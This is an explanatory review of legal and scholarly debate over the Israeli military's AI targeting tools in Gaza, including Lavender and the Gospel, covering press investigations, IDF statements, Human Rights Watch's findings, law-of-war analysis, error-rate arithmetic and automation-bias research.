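# Legal and scholarly analyses of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

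## What the systems are reported to do, and what Human Rights Watch found

The Israeli military uses software to help it find targets in the Gaza Strip. The two programs that have drawn most of the attention are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which concerns people the military suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the main armed groups in Gaza. Both became widely known during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Since then, lawyers, human rights organisations and scholars of technology have argued over whether attacks prepared with such software can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, which limits whom and what a force may attack and how. They also disagree about whether the officers who approve the software's proposals control the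 result, and about who is responsible for an unlawful strike.

The evidence behind this argument is thin. The systems are secret, and Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Outsiders have learned about the systems from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, talks and writings by Israeli officers, the military's own statements, and data the military put online, apparently by mistake.

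### The press investigations

The first detailed account of the Gospel was *‘A mass assassination factory’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call on 30 November 2023. Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, who said the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected operatives. They sorted the targets struck in Gaza into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the family homes of suspected operatives, and "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings. The sources said the army hits power targets mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. According to the military's spokesperson, 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were power targets.

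The figures on pace also come from officials. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war. That is about 430 a day, compared with roughly 100 to 120 a day over 51 days in 2014. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December. None of these totals separates the targets the software proposed from those analysts found by other means.

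Lavender became public on 3 April 2024. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI to generate targets. They described a system that scores residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible strikes. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in roughly 10% of cases. Ynetnews reported that this figure came from an intelligence unit, which checked a random sample of Lavender's results and put its accuracy at 90%, and that the military then approved extensive use. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a marked person had entered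 the family home.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They published their own, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026, so its present wording may differ from the original. According to the IDF, a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF say the Gospel suggests physical objects that an analyst might look into, while Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references intelligence the military already holds.

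The two accounts conflict on these points:

- The officers described a program that predicts who is a member of an armed group. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The June statement, as it now reads, contains only a narrower denial: that the tools select targets on their own.
- According to Abraham, officers could adopt Lavender's lists in the early weeks without examining the raw intelligence, and treated them "as if it were a human decision". The IDF state that analysts must examine the intelligence independently, and that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole ground for treating him as a target.
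- The officers said the army preferred to strike people at home, because it was easier to find them there. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.
- One source told +972 Magazine of general directives such as "Collateral Damage 5", which cleared every target whose destruction would kill five civilians or fewer. Sources told the Guardian of limits of 15 or 20 for low-ranking militants. The IDF say they assess each strike separately, and The Washington Times (2024) quoted a spokesman who denied that anyone was "automatically approved for attack" with 15 to 20 expected casualties.
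- The IDF now write that the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". On 2 November 2023 their spokesperson had said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

The two accounts agree on other matters. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares them and finds them "at least partially consonant". In both, software first processes the data and a person then approves the target. They differ on what that person does. The IDF describe their rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, and both descriptions could be true if units departed from the rules under pressure. Records of how long analysts took and how often they rejected a suggestion would do much to settle the dispute, but the IDF's statement gives neither figure.

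### What later reporting added

Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents for *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, published in The Washington Post on 29 December 2024. Three of the people confirmed that Lavender scores each person's likelihood of membership. This supports the account of Abraham's officers over the description of Lavender as a plain database, although the sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both outlets.

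Two people told The Washington Post that before the war the military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. At the outset of the war it lowered the number to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The Post also found that analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommended target. Practice seems to have varied widely, and the 20 seconds that one officer described to Abraham does not represent all of it. Reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. The IDF replied that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

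The Gospel and Lavender are part of a larger set of systems. Another program, Fire Factory, analysed data so that the military could plan air strikes quickly, and the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) dates its first combat use to 2021. The Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from many algorithms. Commercial technology supports this work. The Associated Press (2025) found in internal company information that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October attack. This increase does not show how the military chose any particular target.

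Most of the new material in 2026 was testimony and argument. In September the documentary *Naza*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, presented accounts from soldiers. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, relays a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reportedly said that the army had struck 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets. The essay is openly polemical, but two people had already given The Washington Post a similar account, saying that the target bank ran low and the military used the Gospel to refill it.

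### Human Rights Watch's four tools

On 10 September 2024 Human Rights Watch published a question-and-answer document on the technology and the law. The organisation used public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and material the Israeli military had put online. It had no access to the tools. It had sent the military detailed questions on 13 May but received no reply, according to the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024).

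The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are three of the four tools. The fourth, which had attracted less notice, tracks mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of areas that the military has ordered people to leave. In October 2023, journalists at a command headquarters in Beersheba saw the system's map of Gaza, divided into 620 sections, each coloured according to how much of its population had left. Officers told them that this information influenced what the military could do in a given place and which weapons it would use.

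In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appears to be related data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks, the code listed population figures, information on civilian movements and the military's presence, a running count of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures matched ten-year-old census data, and the entries on troop positions matched the ground invasion as it stood in mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the military used them for. It noted that the data resembled the monitoring system described in press reports, and believed they were also meant for projecting civilian harm.

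According to a soldier's account in The Washington Post, analysts estimated occupancy for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of people present in a district by the number thought to live there. They estimated the number present from phones connecting to a nearby tower. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed green and the building could go to a commander for decision. The soldier objected that the method ignored dead batteries and children without phones. As a hypothetical example, if 500 of a district's 1,000 residents had stayed but only 250 of them had working phones, the result would be 25% and the software would show green, even though half the residents were still there.

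Human Rights Watch raises the same objection to the evacuation tool, and it applies more strongly to finding a single person. Triangulation estimates a phone's position from the towers it can reach, so it gives an area rather than a point. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and bombing had damaged the telephone network, which made these estimates less accurate. The organisation also considers satellite positioning data from the phone itself too inaccurate for precision attacks. Even an exact position would locate only the phone, and people in a war zone change devices and numbers. Human Rights Watch therefore concludes that phone location alone cannot establish that a particular person is in a particular house. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that works as Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but did not confirm further technical details.

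### How a suspicion score comes about

Human Rights Watch relied on two Israeli officers for its account of Lavender. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool is either Lavender or another built on the same technology. This inference is reasonable, and the talk is hard to reconcile with the IDF's later denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) state as fact that Lavender uses the method described in the talk.

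The method is positive-unlabeled learning. It works in roughly this way:

1. The military assembles data on the whole population, such as phone records, movements, contacts and membership of chat groups.
2. It labels a small number of people as positive examples, because it already regards them as members of an armed group.
3. Everyone else stays unlabelled. This group consists mostly of civilians, but it also contains members whom the military has not identified.
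4. An algorithm looks for patterns that are more common among the labelled people than in the rest, and gives every unlabelled person a score for resemblance.
5. Officers choose a threshold, and the system marks the people who score above it.

Human Rights Watch calls the unlabelled data "negative", which is slightly imprecise because nobody has established that these people are civilians. This is why errors are so hard to measure. Developers can check an ordinary classifier against known examples of both groups. Here they can test how many known members the algorithm recognises, but they have no confirmed civilians to test it on. If an unlabelled person receives a high score, the algorithm may have found a hidden member or made a mistake.

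The wrongly flagged share, the fraction of proposed targets whom the military may not lawfully attack, depends heavily on how many hidden members there are. In an invented example, the system marks 20,000 of a million unlabelled people, and tests on known members show that it catches 80% of them. If the million include 20,000 hidden members, 16,000 of the marked people are members and 4,000 are civilians, so the wrongly flagged share is 20%. If there are only 10,000 hidden members, 8,000 of the marked people are members and 12,000 are civilians, so the share is 60%. The system's output looks the same in both cases. The calculation also assumes that hidden members behave like known ones, which may be false, since the military presumably found the known ones because of something they did.

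Checking a sample by hand, as the military reportedly did, is a way around the problem, but the result depends on whom the checkers count as a member. The training labels depend on the same judgment. According to Fortune (2024), the data used to train Lavender reportedly included civil defence workers. Human Rights Watch warns that Israeli authorities define terrorist organisations broadly, and that similar definitions in the training data would affect the scores. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, adds that there has been no indication of any process to correct the model while it is in use.

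Human Rights Watch relied on a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, for its account of the traits that raise a person's score. Sariel describes a "target machine" that considers a person's social connections, chat groups shared with a suspect, and repeated changes of phone or address. Three months after Human Rights Watch published its account, sources gave The Washington Post a very similar list for Lavender, which also included being named in Hamas files. Most of these are proxy features, observable traits that are statistically associated with membership in an armed group but are not themselves a legal ground for attack. People who have fled their homes under bombardment also change addresses and phones.

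Much less is known about the Gospel. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses positive-unlabeled learning too. The organisation could not document when and where the military used any of the four tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. It therefore assesses what the tools can reliably show and does not attribute any particular strike to them.

### The legal conclusions

Human Rights Watch treats the tools as decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend information for a person who then decides whether to attack. It does not class them as autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets from sensor data without a further human decision. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, takes the same view. The campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch supports,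 therefore does not directly cover these tools. The organisation nonetheless sees similar dangers in them, since nobody can properly check how the algorithms reach their results and users tend to trust them too much (automation bias).

The existing rules of IHL apply to any attack, whatever software helped to prepare it. Three are central:

- Distinction permits attacks only on military objectives, combatants, members of organised armed groups and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities.
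- The duty to take feasible precautions requires an attacker to do what is practicable to verify a target and to reduce harm to civilians. It appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Israel has not joined, and also in customary law, which binds Israel regardless.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

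On distinction, Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses the law's presumption that a person is a civilian. The system rates the whole population, using criteria that an algorithm developed and that do not come from IHL. Neither "terrorist" nor "power target" is a category in that law. A high-rise does not become a lawful target just because destroying it would put pressure on Hamas; the attacker must still satisfy all three rules. On precautions, the organisation objects to the phone data. Where's Daddy? also raises a question of proportionality. The law does not prohibit attacking a lawful target at home, but the attacker must weigh the expected deaths of family and neighbours, and Human Rights Watch found it unclear whether the military does so.

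Human Rights Watch's main conclusion is that Israeli forces violate the laws of war if they act on the recommendations of Lavender or the Gospel without sufficient scrutiny or further information, as the press has reported, and civilians are harmed as a result. Serious violations committed with criminal intent are war crimes. The organisation also states, with fewer reservations, that Israel's mass surveillance of Gaza's residents is incompatible with international human rights law, including the right to privacy.

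Human Rights Watch recommends that no targeting decision rest solely on what a machine-learning tool proposes. The IDF say that this is already their rule. On this point the disagreement is factual and depends on what analysts did with the names and buildings they received. But Human Rights Watch also holds that positive-unlabeled learning is inadequate even for informing the choice of a lawful target. If that is right, an analyst's care would not make Lavender's list an adequate starting point.

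## Whether acting on a machine's suggestion can satisfy the law of war

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law at the University of Reading and a distinguished scholar at the US Military Academy at West Point, does not share Human Rights Watch's doubts about the tools. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), he argues that neither system is inherently unlawful and that a force using them properly should make fewer mistakes.

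Schmitt argues that a modern military collects more intelligence than its analysts can read, and that when they overlook some of it or send it to the wrong place, the military may attack the wrong target. Software that gathers everything known about a building or a person reduces this risk and leaves analysts more time for assessment. Schmitt therefore thinks it "at least arguable" that failing to use such tools would sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Planners who know which part of a building fighters are using may also be able to choose a weapon that spares the rest.

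Schmitt's example for Lavender is an intercepted call about a coming rocket attack, made from the phone of a man the military already suspects. An analyst searches the database for everything it holds on him, so the software adds evidence to an existing suspicion. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described the reverse, in which the software supplied the name and an analyst then checked it, sometimes barely. Schmitt's argument is persuasive for the first use, but its strength for the second depends on how often the software names the wrong person. He relied on the Israeli military's description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function, and wrote six months before The Washington Post reported that it scores people. He also states that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the military uses either system.

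Schmitt considers the criticism of the 20-second check "somewhat isolated" from the rest of the process, of which the check is only one step. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, the Israeli scholars Mimran and Dahan (2024) write that an intelligence officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and sometimes reject it. Mimran and Dahan call the press account alarming if accurate, and want this separate review to apply without exceptions.

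A hasty first check would matter a great deal if those in the target room accepted that the person was a fighter and discussed only the weapon and the expected damage, but less if they re-examined the evidence of the person's status. Mimran and Dahan write that legal advisers verify the facts as well as the law, but they are describing the formal procedure and give no figures for how long the review took or how many targets it rejected during the war.

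### Time and technical knowledge

Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey object to the pace of the process and, in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024), write about the harm to civilians from unregulated decision-support systems. Mimran and Dahan relay the argument that if staff cannot look closely at a target, it is hard to see how the software helps them take precautions, and that the number of targets may make human judgement meaningless.

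In his Opinio Juris commentary, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott compared the claim of careful review with the military's own figures. The air force announced that it had struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours and 3,600 in the first 100, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza. Elliott assumes that about 10 of them were reviewing targets at any one time, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. He finds it implausible that they could keep up a diligent review.

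This calculation casts serious doubt on the reviews but does not prove that they were inadequate. The number of lawyers on shift is a guess, and Elliott accepts that the military had probably validated some targets before the war. A former military lawyer commented under the article that a lawyer need not review every target file. Elliott replied that no Israeli troops were on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so many of the targets were probably not urgent enough to justify a shortened procedure. Urgency matters because an attacker under fire can do less checking than one choosing targets for a planned air campaign. Elliott hypothesizes that the military designed the tools to help analysts, but that they became a means of validating targets under the pressure of the first weeks.

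Time to check a target is of limited use to a commander who does not understand what the software produces. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) discusses the proportionality standard that an international criminal tribunal applied after the wars in Yugoslavia. The tribunal considered what a "reasonably well-informed person" would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Andersin argues that commanders need to know how reliable a recommendation is and why the system might fail. But the law of war sets no required level of technical knowledge and no minimum time for checking a target. Andersin recommends slowing the process down and restricting the use of such systems where many civilians are present.

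### Wolf's test of feasibility

Slowing down has military disadvantages, and the law allows commanders to consider them. Wolf (2025) explains how in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. He uses the press account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate.

Under Wolf's test, a precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians it would spare. The disadvantages include delay, extra staff, greater risk to the attacker's own troops and targets that escape. Suppose a more complex calculation would halve a system's errors but delay its use. If 20 of every 100 people the system flags are civilians, the change spares 10 of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it spares one civilian for every 200 people flagged. The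 law might require the delay in the first case but not in the second.

A military cannot argue that the ban on attacking civilians is too burdensome to obey. Wolf adds that if a system makes extremely many errors and its operators do not correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. The test is also hard to apply because lives and delay cannot be measured on a common scale. Still, a military that has not measured its system's errors cannot weigh the benefit of reducing them, so Wolf treats measuring them as the first possible precaution.

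### Where errors enter

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. Most of the debate has been about the person who approves the target, but many precautions are possible before a name reaches that person.

The first step, legal qualification, is to decide which groups of people or objects are lawful targets. Wolf thinks people probably made this decision without Lavender. The software still reproduces any mistake in it. Police and civil defence workers do not become lawful targets merely because Hamas runs the government that employs them. If the military labels them as operatives, even a perfectly accurate system will flag civilians.

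"Power targets" raise the same problem for buildings. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Pressure on civilians does not count as such an advantage. Even if the Gospel correctly identifies a Hamas office in a tower block, a person must still decide whether that office contributes to military action.

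The military chooses how to sort people into targets and non-targets. If analysts make fewer errors without AI, having them work without it is a possible precaution, even though it is slower. Wolf sees no reason why software must perform worse, and if it performs better, the same reasoning supports Schmitt. Neither Wolf nor Schmitt cites a comparison of the two methods in Gaza.

The law permits attacks on soldiers because they belong to the enemy's armed forces. A uniform is a proxy feature, meaning it is only evidence of that membership. In a war between states it is usually very good evidence, but members of Hamas do not reliably wear uniforms, so a targeting system has to combine many weaker proxies. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows ten such features has a 90% probability of being a target, and one who shows nine might have 80%.

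This partly answers Human Rights Watch's objection that Lavender's criteria do not come from the law of war. Proxy features can be lawful evidence if their combined connection with membership is strong enough. But someone has to establish the strength of that connection under wartime conditions, when civilians also change phones and addresses. The law sets no minimum probability. Schmitt describes the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful.

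Wolf imagines a system that flags only people who show every sign of being a target. Of the people it flags, 99% are real targets, but it misses half of all real targets because they do not show every sign. If the military lowered the threshold to 90% of the signs, the system would find more real targets but also flag more civilians.

The overall error rate can mislead a commander weighing this trade-off, as invented figures show. Suppose there are 40,000 fighters. The strict threshold finds 20,000 of them and wrongly flags about 200 civilians. A looser one finds 32,000, but 10% of the people it flags, about 3,560, are civilians. Some commanders would find 10% tolerable, but about 22% of the people flagged only by the looser threshold are civilians. A commander deciding whether to loosen the threshold should look at the 22% figure. Press sources say that the military broadened its criteria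 during the war.

### What "90% accurate" means

Lavender's reported 90% accuracy could mean at least two things. To illustrate the difference, this example assumes a population of 2.3 million, made up of 40,000 fighters and 2.26 million civilians.

| | 90% of the people flagged are fighters | The system classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 37,000 | 262,000 |
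| Fighters among them | 33,300 | 36,000 |
| Civilians among them | 3,700 | 226,000 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 10% | 86% |

The second system classifies 90% of the population correctly, yet most of the people it flags are civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. A system that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. For a system to flag 36,000 fighters and keep the civilian share of the people it flags to 10%, it could misclassify only 4,000 civilians, or fewer than two in every thousand.

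The reported total of 37,000 people and check of a sample fit the first meaning better. The ambiguity also appears in the legal literature. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as a share of all non-targets, but later uses the term for a share of the people flagged.

Andersin uses the first meaning to calculate that 3,700 people "were unlawfully targeted" if the military attacked everyone on the list. The calculation assumes that no later reviewer removed a civilian. It also treats every mistake as a violation, but an attacker who took all feasible precautions and had reasonable grounds for a mistaken belief may not have broken the law. The figure is better understood as the number of civilians whom later reviewers needed to remove from the list.

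### What the human check can catch

Wolf describes two ways a person can catch the system's errors. The first is a plausibility test, in which the analyst looks at some of the underlying data and asks whether the result makes sense. This requires time, training and access to the data. The second is to check information the system has not yet processed.

Checking that a target is male belongs to the second kind. According to the press accounts, the officers assumed that the armed groups had no female operatives, so any woman on the list had to be an error. But the check cannot catch a man who was wrongly flagged, such as a civil defence worker, a fighter's relative or someone with the same name as a fighter.

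If 500 of the 3,700 people wrongly flagged in the example are women, a perfect check of sex removes them and leaves 3,200 civilian men on a list of 36,500. The wrongly flagged share falls from 10% to just under 9%. The improvement would probably be smaller if the system had already used sex in its calculation. Schmitt points out that some targets are quick to verify, and a 20-second check could be adequate for a rocket launcher in plain view. But when the software has inferred a man's membership from his contacts and movements, confirming his sex does not test that inference.

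### Finding the right person

A correct name can still lead to an attack on the wrong person. Soldiers who meet a uniformed enemy classify and locate him at the same moment. The military reportedly did this in two steps, using Lavender to classify people and Where's Daddy? to locate them, so each step could add its own errors. If 90% of the people on a list are lawful targets, and the military locates the listed person correctly 90% of the time, only 81% of its attacks will be aimed at a lawful target who is there. This assumes that the two kinds of error are independent.

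The duty to verify also covers this stage. Wolf recalls the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers mistook for another building. Israel has also used facial recognition in Gaza, and Andersin cites an Israeli official who said it sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The technology works less well in poor light, at awkward angles and in dust. Even a correct match establishes only who someone is, not whether the law permits attacking them.

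### Strikes on homes

Andersin is concerned that the military bombed families without verifying whether each member was taking part in hostilities. The law does not require every person in a house to be a lawful target, but the attacker must take feasible precautions to protect those who are not.

Choosing when and where to attack is one of these precautions. Wolf observes that attacking people at home appears to maximise the harm to civilians rather than reduce it. The reported reason for doing so is that people are easier to find at home. This is a real military consideration, but its weight depends on the target. Suppose an officer expects a junior fighter to leave his house alone the next morning. An immediate strike could kill his whole family, while waiting might mean losing track of him, which would make little military difference. The case for waiting is much weaker if the target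 is about to direct a rocket attack.

The reported allowances for civilian deaths, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny applying automatically, are fixed numbers that cover only the expected harm and leave out the military advantage that the attacker must weigh against it. Fifteen civilian deaths might be clearly excessive in an attack on a junior fighter who could be attacked elsewhere, but open to dispute if the target were a senior commander. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment in which legal and military experts could not agree on the greatest acceptable loss of civilian life.

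From 2011 the United States used cut-off values for expected civilian deaths to determine when an officer had to ask a superior for approval. These values were not meant to define what was lawful, but Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that such values can still influence the legal decision, because a commander may come to see any harm below the limit as acceptable. Dorsey traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War and warns that AI could strengthen it by making estimates look more objective than they are.

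Dorsey also stresses that an attacker must first take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. An officer who begins with an allowance of 15 civilian deaths may never ask whether striking at a different hour would kill no civilians. Dorsey presents this as a risk and does not show that it happened in a particular Israeli strike.

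It is unclear whether the Gospel supplies any of these estimates. Andersin writes that it calculates expected casualties, while Schmitt writes that neither system does. Whatever their source, the estimates should account for doubts about the target. If there is a one in five chance that the fighter is not in the house, the anticipated military advantage of striking it is smaller, but the danger to the neighbours is the same.

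### What casualty figures can show

Andersin cites a death toll of more than 40,000 Palestinians by August 2024 as a reason for serious concern about AI in targeting. The figure gives the scale of the harm but not how many of the dead were fighters, how many died in attacks that the software helped to prepare, or how carefully anyone verified the targets.

Even from an accurate count of civilian deaths, an analyst could learn little about how well a force verified its targets. If a force identifies every target correctly but bombs them at home, killing 15 civilians with each fighter, about 94% of the people it kills are civilians. The share would be only 50% for a force that attacks people who are alone but mistakes civilians for fighters half the time, although its verification is far worse. A high civilian share may therefore result from the choice of time, place and weapon, from mistaken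 identity, or from both.

An intelligence record of the fighters a military believes it has killed could help to estimate the civilian share of deaths. The record would be incomplete if the military had not identified all the dead fighters. If it used the same labels as the target lists, it would also repeat their mistakes, so a dead civil defence worker the military had wrongly listed as an operative would count as a fighter.

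Casualty figures are more informative when investigators can match them to individual strikes. Dorsey recommends comparing the harm planners expected with the harm that occurred. If the estimates repeatedly proved too low, commanders could not reasonably keep relying on the same method. To judge how well analysts verified the targets, investigators would also need the evidence the analysts had before each attack.

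## Whether a person's approval amounts to control

The Israeli military's main answer to its critics is that a person approves every target. How much protection this gives depends on what that person can do in practice. An officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen is allowed to reject the target but has almost no basis for doing so. Critics call this kind of approval nominal and ask for "meaningful human control", which means that the person must have the time, information and authority to judge the target.

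### How the demand reached decision-support systems

The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which a group of government experts has discussed for years under a UN weapons convention. Villar writes in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026), a post on Opinio Juris, that the experts gradually shifted their attention from the weapons to the people using them. States have not agreed on what human involvement requires. Some accept a "sufficient" or "appropriate" level, while others insist on "meaningful" control. A weapon with a human in the loop, which fires only after a person approves, seemed to meet the demand for human involvement. Villar thinks this made it easier for militaries to adopt decision-support systems, since a person authorises each target.

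Villar distinguishes control, which is the ability to step in before an attack, from judgement, which means examining the circumstances and deciding whether the target is lawful. For example, a civilian who takes part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so. An officer with a working "reject" button has control over an attack on such a person, but cannot judge whether it is lawful without knowing what the person is doing at the time.

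In December 2023, soon after the first reports on the Gospel, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic made a similar objection in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. They accepted that the Gospel is not an autonomous weapon, but wrote that anyone who takes comfort from this is mistaken. They doubted that operators know what data the system uses, how its success rate was measured, or how each update affects its accuracy.

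### Why people accept what a machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an officer to approve targeting a man whom the software wrongly flagged or, because the software raised no alert, to overlook a family that has returned to a building.

Several conditions make these errors more likely. An officer who is short of time uses the recommendation instead of searching for evidence. An opaque output, such as a score of 85 without reasons, gives the officer no specific claim to check. A system's good record can also make the officer less careful. A 2016 review found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

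Quotas add to the pressure to approve targets, because someone has to replace each target that an analyst rejects. According to Israeli press reports from 2019, soldiers in the military's targeting directorate complained that superiors pressed them to work faster and rewarded the most productive teams with days off.

An officer may also face personal consequences for rejecting a recommendation. If the person rejected is a fighter who later kills soldiers, colleagues can trace the decision, whereas if the officer approves a civilian, the military may simply record the person killed as an operative. Psychologists have found that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make rejection easier, but an army that wants more targets can reverse this. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium*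 (2024) that the speed and volume of recommendations create a climate in which staff feel they should not ignore them.

### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn report the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from features such as the shape of the tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

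People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge produces overconfidence in the technology. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice could be right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, and guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to accept help.

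Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. These are the results for the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves:

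| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also better at the task, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that military training helps, although they did not test this.

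Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was no more accurate in those rounds, so the cadets were responding to the description. Officers told that a unit has checked a system and found it 90% accurate may respond the same way.

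### Do commanders distrust machines?

Michael Schmitt replies to the concern about automation bias that commanders often distrust machines. History has examples of both too much trust and too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

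The last row of the table seems to support Schmitt, since participants failed to switch to correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but it probably overstates their distrust. The researchers analysed 1,592 rounds with AI advice, which is close to the total one would expect (about 1,560) from 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the participant had already chosen the AI's answer and had no reason to switch. This would also hide some automation bias, because a participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to it.

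None of this experimental evidence comes from Gaza or from Israeli officers. The participants had no superiors demanding targets, and their decisions could not kill anyone. They formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas Lavender reportedly supplied the name first. They also had a picture to check the advice against.

The Israeli evidence consists of conflicting testimony. Officers told +972 Magazine that they treated Lavender's output like a human decision, but some reserve officers have said that analysts refused to rely on scores they could not explain, and that the military abandoned systems for that reason. RUSI adds that procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza, so approval may have amounted to control in some units but not others.

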